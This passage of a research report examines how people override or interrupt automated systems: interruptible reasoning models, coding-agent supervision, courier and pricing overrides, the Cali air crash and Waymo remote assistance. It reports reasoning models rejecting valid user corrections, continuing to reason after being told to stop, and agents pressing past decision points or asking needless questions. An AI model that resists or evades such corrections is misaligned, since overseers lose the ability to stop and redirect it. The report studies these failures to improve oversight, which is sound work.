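Models can also reject a valid correction. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They altered mathematics and programming problems, let a model reason for a while, then inserted a message that restored the original problem. In one problem, a jury's scores ran from 0 to y, and the message changed the range to 1 to y. The model wrote that this contradicted the problem statement and alternated between the two ranges. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt. Accuracy fell by as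 much as 60% when the message came late.

They reduced the problem by adding a few sentences in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder ones and on programming. The sentences don't verify anything, so a system that uses them should first check who sent the message. Otherwise, it would give the user's authority to anyone able to insert text.

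The same study tested two other interruptions. When the researchers cut off the reasoning and demanded an answer, some models kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they reasoned in code comments. An operator who pressed stop would therefore still have to wait. When told to hurry, models sometimes gave up almost at once. In one lottery problem, GPT-OSS had correctly counted 115 winning draws out of 210 before it was told to hurry. It then only had to divide 1/210 by 115/210, but it got 1/105 instead of 1/115.

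These were fairly small models with published weights, because the companies behind most leading models don't let outsiders insert text into their models' reasoning. The tasks involved no tools or outside actions. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes a model built to read new messages while it is still thinking. In its example, a user who has asked for an essay on caffeine asks for a haiku about a cat instead, and the model switches. This interruption is easy to handle because the model doesn't need to keep anything from the essay.

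### What a script leaves out

The interruptions in all these tests are scripted, which makes them repeatable but also unusually easy to handle. In InterruptBench, the message is clear, correct and necessary, and it arrives at 60% of the length of the earlier run, whatever the agent is doing. People are more likely to step in when they notice a mistake, or just before an action that would be hard to undo. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, point out that agents often carry on past critical decisions or ask for confirmation they don't need. Tests that send messages on a fixed schedule can't show whether an agent gives people a chance to intervene at the right moment.

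The simulated user in InterruptBench also doesn't look at the result and object again. A real user might look at the map, see downtown in the "From" field and repeat the instruction. The scores may therefore understate what a person and an agent would achieve together, but they also don't measure the annoyance of having to repeat an instruction.

The tests also don't measure whether an agent understands the scope of an override. Each test, like the earlier rollback test StreamBench, ends with the task, so an agent that follows a correction during the task but forgets it afterwards gets full marks. Researchers could add a related task and check whether the agent still applies the correction where it should and nowhere else.

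### People who edit the plan

Experiments with real users provide some of what the scripts lack. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. The researchers examined what happened when people took part in each stage.

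People could repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, and the agent then did better. But in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. Taking part was also mentally demanding and left people less confident in their decisions. It didn't help them judge when to trust the agent, and He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting it when it was wrong. The airline pilots who accepted the computer's route between two storms had a similar difficulty, though they were far more expert at their task.

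Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* (2025) also lets users edit an agent's plan before it starts. Its developers expected this to help because users know how they want a task done and may plan better than the agent in some areas. They also hoped that users who had seen the plan could monitor the agent less closely. The results from He and colleagues are a reason to be careful about reducing monitoring, because a user who has approved a plausible but faulty plan and is watching less closely would be less likely to notice when it goes wrong.

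## Records of use: delivery drivers, dispatchers and users of coding agents

Logs from delivery fleets and coding tools seldom show what would have happened if a person hadn't stepped in, so it is hard to tell from them whether an override was right.

Drivers often leave the planned route. Li and Phillips, who studied a large soft-drink company's deliveries in Mexico and the United States, found that 75% of deliveries did not follow the planned order. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (Kim, Kang and Sohn, 2026) cites studies of ordinary travellers in which only 40% to 60% took the quickest route.

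Such figures depend heavily on how researchers count deviations. Suppose the plan is to visit five customers in the order 1-2-3-4-5, and the driver goes to customer 5 first and then follows the plan. All five deliveries are out of position, although the driver made only one decision that differed from the plan.

Drivers may have good reasons to depart from the planned route, such as avoiding a street outside a school in the morning or visiting an office when somebody is there to take the parcel. *Algorithm Aversion*, a study of a ridesharing platform, found that drivers were less likely to follow advice about where to go when it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time, or with what other drivers were doing. Some of these drivers probably had information the software lacked, and others were following habit or other drivers.

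### Couriers in Shanghai

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, tried to measure how much time couriers lose when they depart from the fastest route. They analysed 54,390 routes of 3 to 19 stops, taken from six months of records from 1,733 couriers in Shanghai. They used the records to train a model that predicts travel times between addresses at different hours. They then computed the order of stops with the lowest predicted time, and recomputed it from the courier's new position after every delivery.

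Couriers went to the computed next stop 47% of the time. They did so 65% of the time with two parcels left, when a random choice would match half the time, and less than 30% of the time with 14 or more left. Couriers preferred nearby stops. Other things being equal, they were 1.65 times as likely to choose the computed stop as another one, but this preference disappeared if the computed stop was 37% further away in both distance and time.

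The median route was 54% longer in predicted time than the computed best. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul conclude that departures usually harm performance. Couriers with 11 days or fewer on the job did worse on average (125% longer, against 83% for the rest), but the medians were almost the same, because the difference came mostly from a small number of very poor routes.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 54%. The researchers didn't know what navigation tools the couriers had, so many couriers may never have seen the route they supposedly rejected. The researchers also judged each courier's route by the same predictions used to choose the computed one. Suppose two routes would both take 60 minutes, but the model predicts 50 for one and 70 for the other. The computer picks the first, and a courier who picks the second appears to be 40% slower. Only 6.2% of couriers' routes matched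 or beat the computed one, and a courier could beat it only because the predictions changed during the day.

By this measure, the dispatcher who sends the van along S-B-G to avoid the flood makes the trip a third longer, from 9 minutes to 12.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul looked for signs that couriers knew more than the model. If couriers were choosing longer-looking routes because of traffic, they should have completed those routes faster than predicted, but the data showed no such pattern. This is fair evidence that couriers weren't finding unexpectedly fast roads. However, the test would miss a courier who avoided an unexpectedly slow one. For example, a courier who takes S-B-G because the other road is flooded still finishes in the predicted 12 minutes.

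Other data show a smaller gap. *When to Match* (2026) cites an analysis in which actual delivery travel time averaged 3.8 minutes, or 21%, more than that of the computed shortest tour. That figure includes delays from traffic and weather as well as the effects of the drivers' choices.

### Drivers depart when they expect trouble

Because drivers choose when to depart from the plan, comparing trips that followed it with trips that didn't can give the wrong answer about whether departures help, even with perfect records. The table shows two imaginary sets of 100 trips from S to G. In the first, the road from A to G is flooded on 20 trips, and the drivers know it and take S-B-G. In the second, the road never floods, and drivers take S-B-G on 20 trips out of habit.

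| | Drivers avoid a flood | Drivers follow a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the 80 trips that followed the plan | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Average time on the 20 trips that departed | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Time those 20 trips would have taken on the planned route | 24 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Effect of each departure | Saves 12 minutes | Wastes 3 minutes |

A log contains only the first two rows, which are identical. This selection problem can also make departures from the plan look better than they are, for instance if experienced drivers depart from it more often and would have been faster on any route.

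Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing trips made in similar conditions. Leroy, Caris and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2.4 million picks by warehouse workers and found that workload, congestion and aisle layout may affect how often workers leave the prescribed route. These could also affect how long a job takes, so a fair comparison has to allow for them. But researchers can allow only for conditions that somebody recorded. If the company had a record of the flood, the planner could have used it, and the driver might not have needed to leave the route.

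A forecast that a driver will depart from the planned route can help a planner estimate arrival times, but it doesn't show whether the driver is right. Li and Phillips could predict drivers' decisions to depart with 71% accuracy in Mexico and 84% in the United States. If three quarters of deliveries in both countries were out of order, always guessing "departs" would be right about 75% of the time. Konovalenko, Hvattum and Iversen (2025), in *Predicting Last-Mile Delivery Route Deviations Using Machine Learning*, improved prediction accuracy by 19% over earlier methods on more than 20,000 routes from a Norwegian company.

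### Blocking overrides at random

A company can avoid the selection problem by carrying out only a random selection of the overrides people propose. The online fashion retailer Zalando did this with prices. Its software sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can override it with a larger one. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company blocked the overrides on randomly chosen products. In the first, the managers didn't know about the experiment, so it couldn't affect what they proposed.

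The first experiment ran for 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit risk, it included only the worst half of overrides, based on the profit margins the company forecast for the manager's price and the software's price. The second ran for 13 days and covered the whole product range, about 650,000 products in eight countries. The effects on these products were as follows:

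| Overrides blocked | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, worst-rated half | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | −38% | −13%, not significant |
| Second experiment, worse-rated half | −21% | +11%, not significant |
| Second experiment, better-rated half | −51% | −32% |

The 237% looks large partly because these products had been earning little. The second experiment is more informative about overrides in general. Blocking the better half of the overrides clearly reduced profit, which the average does not show.

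The managers' main weakness was that they set a single discount for each product across all countries, whereas the software set a separate one for each country. A manager who knew that a style had gone out of fashion in one market would therefore cut its price in all of them. Limiting such an override to one country might have made use of the manager's knowledge and avoided much of the harm, but the experiments didn't test this. They were also too short to show the eventual cost of unsold clothes, and clearing excess stock was one of the managers' reasons for discounting.

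The software's own forecast helped to separate good overrides from bad ones, even though it didn't include what the managers knew. A route planner could similarly treat a detour that adds 40 minutes on its map as more doubtful than one that adds 3. It would be safer for the planner to ask the dispatcher about a doubtful detour than to refuse it, because refusing a good detour could send a van into the water, whereas Zalando loses some profit if it blocks a good override.

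*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) reports that managers' overrides at a car-parts retailer reduced profit overall, but that managers did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing. This is plausible, since software that learns from past sales has less data on newer products.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that warehouse packers at Alibaba departed from their packing instructions on 5.8% of packages, sometimes because they had better information and sometimes because the instructions were too awkward to follow. The researchers built software that predicted when a packer would switch to a larger box and adjusted the instruction in advance. In a randomised trial, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% of the packages the software targeted, and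 packing them took 4.5% less time. The time saving is the more convincing result, because telling packers to use the largest box every time would also prevent them from switching to a larger one.

### The Amazon routing challenge

In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, a competition to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit their stops. The data covered more than 6,000 real routes. For each route, teams had the location and delivery window of every stop, the estimated travel times between stops, and the order the driver had used. Each stop also had a label for its zone, a small area containing several stops.

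The score measured how closely a team's stop order matched the driver's, regardless of which route was quicker, and zero was a perfect match. It multiplied how often stops that were neighbours on one route were far apart on the other by how much travel time separated the mismatched stops. A route driven exactly backwards would also score zero, because every stop keeps its neighbours.

The winning entry, described in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) by Cook, Held and Helsgaun, added rules extracted from past routes to an ordinary route planner. The planner then used local search, which starts with a complete route and keeps making small changes that improve it. The second- and third-placed teams also turned patterns in the data into rules. One strong pattern was that drivers usually finish all the stops in one zone before starting the next. The order in which they visited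 the zones also followed some patterns.

A planner can express some of what drivers do as a short list of rules, but it isn't clear how much of this was the drivers' own knowledge. The zone labels came with Amazon's data, and Mesa, Montoya and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* that these methods work well when routing software helped to plan the original routes. They expect considerably worse predictions for companies that plan without it. The rules may therefore partly reflect how Amazon's software plans routes.

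Mesa and colleagues also consider what it costs to respect habit. For one set of stops, they compare three routes.

| Route | Travel time | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Quickest the software found | 172 minutes | |
| Compromise, closer to Amazon's route | 174.5 minutes | 1.5% |
| Amazon's route | 177 minutes | 2.9% |

Five extra minutes is worth it if the longer route is safer or easier to drive. But across 1,000 similar routes a day, it would add up to 83 hours of driving, and the compromise would halve that. All three routes keep the stops in each zone together, so the comparison doesn't measure any time that rule adds.

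It is uncertain whose habit adds the five minutes. The paper's text attributes the 177-minute route to an Amazon driver, but the caption describes it as Amazon's plan. If the caption is right, the extra time comes from the company's planning rules and not the driver's preferences. Even if a driver chose the route, the times are estimates, and a driver who knows where to park might finish it sooner than the route with the shortest estimated time.

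### Learning unwritten rules from edited plans

Dispatchers' edits are easier to interpret when a company keeps both the computed plan and the one it carried out. In *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling*, Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026) used such records from a Canadian forestry company whose staff routinely adjusted the computed log-truck schedules by hand. The researchers wanted the planner to learn the unwritten rules behind these edits so that staff wouldn't have to make the same changes every day.

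They trained three kinds of model to predict whether a given truck would use a given road on a given day. The planner then minimises the ordinary cost plus a penalty, λ, for each choice that differs from the prediction. Suppose a model trained on past edits predicts S-B-G. S-A-G differs from that prediction on four roads, two that it uses and two that it leaves out, so it scores 9 + 4λ. S-B-G scores 12, so the planner chooses it when λ is above 0.75.

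A combination of the three models satisfied the rules at the lowest extra cost and reduced manual work. The method is meant for standing rules, such as a low bridge that certain trucks can't pass under. Abdellaoui and colleagues leave out one-off disruptions such as road closures, which would include floods. However, a flood that lasts for weeks may look much like a standing rule in a log.

The method learns from plans that the company carried out, treating choices that appear in them as workable and all others as unworkable. But a road may be missing from those plans simply because nobody needed it. Abdellaoui and colleagues also acknowledge that staff edit plans under time pressure and without seeing the effect on the whole schedule, so the planner may learn the staff's mistakes as rules.

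Kim and colleagues infer individual drivers' route preferences from their vehicle tracks, as in the inverse reinforcement learning applied to taxi drivers. Their model estimates how strongly a particular driver would want to avoid each road, given the trip and the traffic, and then finds the route with the lowest total. Training adjusts the estimates until this route matches the one the driver took.

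As with the taxi drivers, many sets of road weights fit the same route. If a driver takes S-B-G, the weight on the road from A to G might be 9 minutes or 90, since anything above 8 makes S-A-G worse. Kim and colleagues keep the weights close to average travel times, so their model would give a figure nearer 9. That seems about right for a driver who dislikes a junction but is far too low for a flood. The method reproduced drivers' routes better than the models it was compared with, which is useful for a personal navigation app. A dispatch office would also need to know whether a driver's habits were worth copying.

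### How people supervise a coding agent

Software companies can observe supervision on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code. By default, users approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can switch to automatic approval and interrupt when they want to. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

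| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the user interrupts | 5%, at about 10 sessions | About 9% |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20%, below 50 sessions | Over 40%, at 750 sessions |

People interrupt the agent more as they give it more freedom. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise. New users check each action in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. It argues against requiring people to approve every action, because that would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

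The explanation is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users are better at noticing problems. Suppose that everyone, however experienced, interrupts 21% of turns under automatic approval and 1% when approving each action. If sessions are equally long, moving from 20% to 40% automatic approval raises the overall rate from 5% to 9%:

new users: 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

experienced users: 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

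In this example, people who used to object by refusing an action now object by interrupting, and nobody has become more watchful. Comparing interruption rates within each of the two kinds of session would test this explanation.

Anthropic mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default setting pushes new users towards approving each action. Software is also unusually easy to check, so the pattern may not carry over to other work. Another problem is selection. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that many sessions.

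Turn length could matter as well. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026. If experienced users have longer turns, they have more time to interrupt each one.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason for interrupting the agent was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had all the help they needed (7%) or wanted to do the next step themselves (7%), and 5% were changing the requirements. Many interruptions weren't objections to the agent's plan, so an agent that treated every one as a rejection would often be wrong. Claude classified the reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

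The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This could reduce the burden on the user, though Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

In data from other companies' agents built on Claude, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement. Complex tasks have more steps, so it is harder to approve each step.

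A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It examines whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. This matters for oversight because someone who can't read the code may have trouble judging when to step in. The sample averages 1.7 sessions per person, so it is better suited to comparing people than to tracking how one person's supervision changes.

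### Judging an override from a log

The outcome of a single override doesn't reliably show whether it was a good decision. For a van at S, avoiding the road from A to G wastes 3 minutes if the road is clear and saves 12 if it is flooded. If the dispatcher has good reason to put the chance of a flood at 30%, the override saves 0.3 × 12 − 0.7 × 3 = 1.5 minutes on average. Yet about seven in ten such overrides will look like mistakes afterwards because the road was clear. A company should therefore judge overrides in groups, and record both the operator's reason and how sure the operator was.

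It also needs evidence about the road the van didn't take. Another vehicle may provide this by driving from A to G soon afterwards. If the planner is keeping every vehicle off that road, a report from a roadside camera or a driver passing A would provide the evidence without sending a van into the water.

Coding agents allow a more direct comparison. A developer can restore the agent's state from just before an interruption and let a copy continue without it, much as Huang and colleagues did with scripted changes in *SWE-Shift*. Running both versions several times would show how much the interruption changed the result. The copy would have to run in isolation so that it couldn't send a second email or change live data. Tests could show which version of the code worked, but only the user could judge which was closer to what they wanted.

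## Incident reports and the rules that followed: an airliner near Cali and driverless taxis

On the night of December 20, 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 from Miami flew into a mountain while descending towards Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Aeronautica Civil, Colombia's aviation authority, includes what the pilots said to each other as they changed the route and the route that the aircraft's computer held at the moment of impact, both of which a log of overrides usually lacks.

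The computer, a flight management system, stored the route as a list of waypoints and could steer the aircraft from one to the next. A line on a screen in front of each pilot showed the path ahead. After a change, the computer connected the points the pilots had entered. Unlike the van's planner, it didn't search for a quicker route, so there was no undo problem. But it carried out one of the pilots' commands so literally that it removed a waypoint they still needed.

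### Going direct to Cali

Cali's airport lies in a long, narrow valley between mountains that rise to 14,000 feet, and in 1995 its controllers had no radar. The arrival route from the north passed a radio beacon at Tulua, about 33 nautical miles from the airport, and then followed the valley to another beacon, Rozo, just short of the runway.

About six minutes before the crash, the controller cleared the flight to Cali and asked the crew to report when they passed Tulua. The captain read this back as a clearance "direct to Cali", and the controller agreed. The captain then gave the computer a "direct to" command for the Cali beacon. This made Cali the next waypoint and deleted every waypoint on the way, including Tulua. *Boeing 757-223*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, notes that Rozo also disappeared from the displayed path.

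A minute later, the controller offered a landing straight in from the north, on runway 19 instead of the planned runway 01. The flight had left Miami nearly two hours late, and the pilots accepted after a four-second exchange. The new approach began at Tulua, the waypoint the computer had just deleted, and the pilots flew past it without noticing.

### The wrong R

The chart for the new approach labelled Rozo "R". One of the pilots (the investigators couldn't tell which) typed R into the computer, which listed 12 beacons with that label, nearest first. Rozo wasn't among them. Colombia had given R to both Rozo and Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá, but the database accepted only one of the two under that label. Its supplier had kept R for Romeo, because Bogotá is the larger city, and stored Rozo under its full name. The pilot made a reasonable guess and chose the first beacon on the list, which was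 Romeo, 132 miles from Cali. The aircraft turned left and flew east for about a minute, still descending.

The screen probably showed that something was wrong. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, a dashed line ran off the map towards the east-northeast before anyone confirmed the change. American's procedures also required the pilot to check the new course and get the other pilot's approval. The pilots did neither, which the investigators attributed mainly to time pressure the pilots had put on themselves. This is a reason not to rely on a preview alone, such as showing a dispatcher the van's next route before it sets off. A message that the new course led away from the airport might have been harder to miss, but the investigators didn't test one.

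By the time the pilots realised that they were off course, they had passed Tulua, and the captain couldn't find it on the computer. They turned right to head straight for the runway's extended centreline. A mountain was now in the way, but the screen didn't show terrain. As in the van example, the direct way back was dangerous because of a hazard missing from the display.

An alarm warned the pilots that they were close to the ground 13 seconds before the recording ended. They applied full power and pulled up, but didn't retract the speedbrakes, which they had extended to descend faster. According to the investigators' initial study, retracting the speedbrakes one second after starting the climb could have put the aircraft 150 feet above the point where it hit the trees.

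### What the computer dropped and what it kept

Engineers recovered the stored route from a memory chip in the wreckage. Tulua was back on the list, followed by R, which still meant Romeo, then the Cali beacon and the approach to runway 01. Rozo was last, under its full name, as a place to circle. The pilots had accepted runway 19 almost five minutes earlier, but the computer still held the abandoned approach to runway 01. Aeronautica Civil thought they would probably have entered the new approach with more time.

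The same could happen to the van. Suppose it is at S and due to collect a parcel at B before driving to G, a trip of 12 minutes. The dispatcher wants to save time and orders it straight to G. A planner that treats this as a "direct to" command deletes the stop at B and returns S-A-G, which takes 9 minutes but uses the flooded road. The stop at B had kept the van off that road, although nobody had put it there for that reason. Tulua was likewise both a point where the crew had to report and the start of the safe route down the valley.

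If the planner put B back into the route, the van would drive there against the dispatcher's order, repeating the undo problem. It is better to keep the deleted waypoint on the screen without steering towards it. Boeing had already developed a software change that did this, but the accident aircraft didn't have it. Aeronautica Civil asked the US regulator to review all aircraft with such computers and require the change where necessary. A dispatcher's screen could also list the stops that an order would remove and ask for confirmation.

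A planner could also ask whether "go to Cali" means that Cali is the next waypoint, or that Cali is the destination and the waypoints before it still apply. The controller, who wanted a report at Tulua, evidently meant the destination, but the captain entered Cali as the next waypoint.

Aeronautica Civil listed the deleted waypoints as a contributing factor, along with the mismatched names, the crew's hurry and the speedbrakes. Its four probable causes all concern the crew. They planned and flew the approach inadequately, failed to break it off, lost track of the terrain and the beacons, and kept using the computer when they should have gone back to basic radio navigation. This ranking seems fair. Although the loss of Tulua from the screen confused the pilots, the aircraft turned towards the mountains because the crew selected Romeo. Keeping Tulua on the screen would have helped mainly before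 they passed it, because the screen showed beacons behind the aircraft only if a pilot asked for them.

There is still a good case for changing the software, because training had already failed to prevent this kind of accident. In 1992, a Thai Airways crew flew into a mountainside near Kathmandu while using a similar computer to work out where they were. American Airlines taught the lessons of that accident to well over 95% of its pilots, probably including the two on the Cali flight, and had begun advising pilots to disengage the computer when it added to their confusion.

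### Who can redirect a driverless taxi

The people in and around a driverless taxi have less power over its route than the pilots of Flight 965, who could change the computer's route at any time. Waymo (2024) explained that its remote staff can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path, but that the car evaluates the proposal and stays in control. The letters that other companies sent to Senator Markey along with Aurora's describe similar arrangements, though Tesla is a partial exception.

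| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff at Waymo, Zoox and Nuro | Answer the car's requests and give guidance, such as a suggested path | The car can reject guidance that it assesses as unsafe |
| Remote staff at Tesla | Change the destination, move the car a short distance or, as a last resort, drive it slowly | The car's software must grant access before a person can drive |
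| Passengers | Ask the car to pull over, change the destination or call support | The car chooses where to stop |
| Police officers and firefighters | Get in and drive the car away | Somebody has to be at the scene |

The companies say the car's software makes the final decision about a proposed path. In one of Waymo's examples, a remote assistant suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car took the assistant's path once the road was clear, so the software changed only the timing, for safety.

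Remote staff also generally can't start an override themselves. Waymo's staff don't watch the cars and respond only when a car sends a request. Tesla's staff connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them a request from the car or a rider. If the map shows a flooded road as open and the sensors don't detect the water, nothing prompts the car to send a request. The car is then in the same position as the confident but mistaken planner in the off-switch game.

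A passenger might notice the water first, but asking the car to pull over stops the trip without giving the planner a road to avoid. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, that if a car can't continue, it instructs riders to stay seated with their seatbelts on, though they may leave if they think it best.

Emergency crews can physically take over a car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that a police officer got into a Waymo and drove it out of the way during the response to a shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. This worked, but it occupied an officer during an emergency.

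### San Francisco without traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, however, a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer.

According to Waymo's filing, these requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m. Some cars stayed at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) describes how the company then directed the cars to pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in waves. The company could therefore redirect the whole fleet without waiting for each car to send a request.

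Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car that can't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved.

A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. A hypothetical team of ten people who each take 30 seconds to answer a request can answer 20 requests a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, 50 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the next car waits two and a half minutes. Waymo's actual staffing depends on cars not all needing help at once. The company told Senator Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars.

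In response, Waymo added a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context it needs and reduces the number of requests. Previously, staff had to respond to each request separately, even when one power cut had caused them all. The regional mark can't show whether a particular junction is clear, so each car still has to check with its own sensors. Waymo also added an alert for staff when these requests suddenly increase.

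The jams may have had other causes. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that the cars might have rejected everything the remote staff proposed, or that a poor system for queuing requests made the delays worse than a lack of staff alone would have. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which the cars need to reach remote staff. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and doesn't mention rejected proposals or lost connections. Its account is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without the records of individual requests.

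Smith also noticed that some of the stopped cars were blocking others. Remote staff who help one car at a time may propose a good path for a car that can't move until the one in front does. A system that planned for the cars together could free them in the right order.

The power cut also makes it harder to say whether the car or the remote assistant makes the final decision. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all driverless taxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo rejects the word "driver" because its staff don't steer and the car can reject their advice. But some of the cars in San Francisco didn't move until a person had answered. In practice, either the software or the remote assistant could keep a car from crossing the junction.

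### When police redirect the traffic

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of two incidents, which Paoletto (2026) describes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. On Highway 280, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back the traffic behind them. The restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo said the incidents near the construction site had caused no injuries or collisions, and it temporarily limited its freeway driving in other markets.

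In a traffic break, the officers override every driver's plan without sending a message, so drivers have to infer the instruction from how the patrol cars move. A planner that classifies a patrol car as slow traffic will try to pass it, treating an order as a disturbance. The department's description doesn't establish whether Waymo's software made this mistake or recognised the officers and failed in some other way.

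The department also said that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. This could be another problem of scope. Adding one closure to the map protects cars at that site, but they will avoid the next closure only if they can recognise it or someone reports it in time.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

A good incident report can establish that a failure is possible and how it happened. The investigators of Flight 965 showed that typing R selected a beacon in Bogotá by repeating the entry. They also ruled out other explanations, such as an aircraft fault or bad weather. But the flight recorder hadn't stored the pilots' entries or display settings, and Aeronautica Civil recommended that future recorders store the entries. A planner's log should likewise include the route and warnings the operator saw, since the final command alone doesn't show what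 the operator believed they were choosing.

The report can't show how often a "direct to" command causes trouble. Pilots in the United States often ask to fly direct to a waypoint, and controllers often agree, but nobody investigates the flights that then land normally. Incident reports about police redirecting driverless taxis have the same limitation, because they leave out the encounters that went well. Three known failures would be a rate of 3% if cars had met officers directing traffic 100 times, but 0.03% if they had met them 10,000 times. The known failures are also a biased sample, because a car that blocks an ambulance or appears in a popular video attracts far more attention than one that waits in a side street.

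Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights on the day of the power cut. The 1,593 long stops equal about 23% of that number, but this may not be a meaningful rate, because the stops include cars caught in ordinary congestion or waiting behind another vehicle, and one car could stop several times. Waymo warns that the total doesn't indicate its effect on traffic and that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed help.

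The companies have better data than they publish. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked how often cars request remote help and how often the answer changes the car's path. Waymo withheld these figures as trade secrets, though it said the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a person replies. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. A regulator could use the requested figures to calculate how often remote staff redirect cars. To find out how often the cars wrongly reject a proposal from remote staff, someone would also have to review a sample of the rejections.

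### The duties on companies

Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, which has applied to driverless cars since July 2026, an emergency official can send a company a message that marks out an area. The company must then, within two minutes, direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. Remote staff can't meet that deadline by dealing with each car in turn if there is a backlog like the one in the example, where a car waited two and a half minutes for an answer. The company needs a command that reaches every car at once.

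The planner must also handle "leave" and "avoid" differently. For a car outside the area, it can forbid the roads inside and search as usual. A car already inside needs a temporary goal outside the area, because the quickest route to its passenger's destination may run past the fire, and the quickest way out may be in the opposite direction. The order also needs an expiry, like any other ban on a road.

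Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after driverless taxis blocked emergency crews. The new regulations require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, and they strengthen state oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). An officer can learn from a plan whom to call and how to move a car, which would have been useful in Austin. Its success will depend on how quickly the company answers and whether the officer at the scene has had the training.

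Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers overrides more generally, requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

This duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The listed uses include safety components in the management of road traffic and systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A planner that assigns deliveries based on how individual drivers behave could be covered, but an ordinary navigation app probably isn't. Article 14 doesn't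 apply directly to driverless cars. The Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval rules and requires the European Commission to take the Act's standards into account when adding to those rules.

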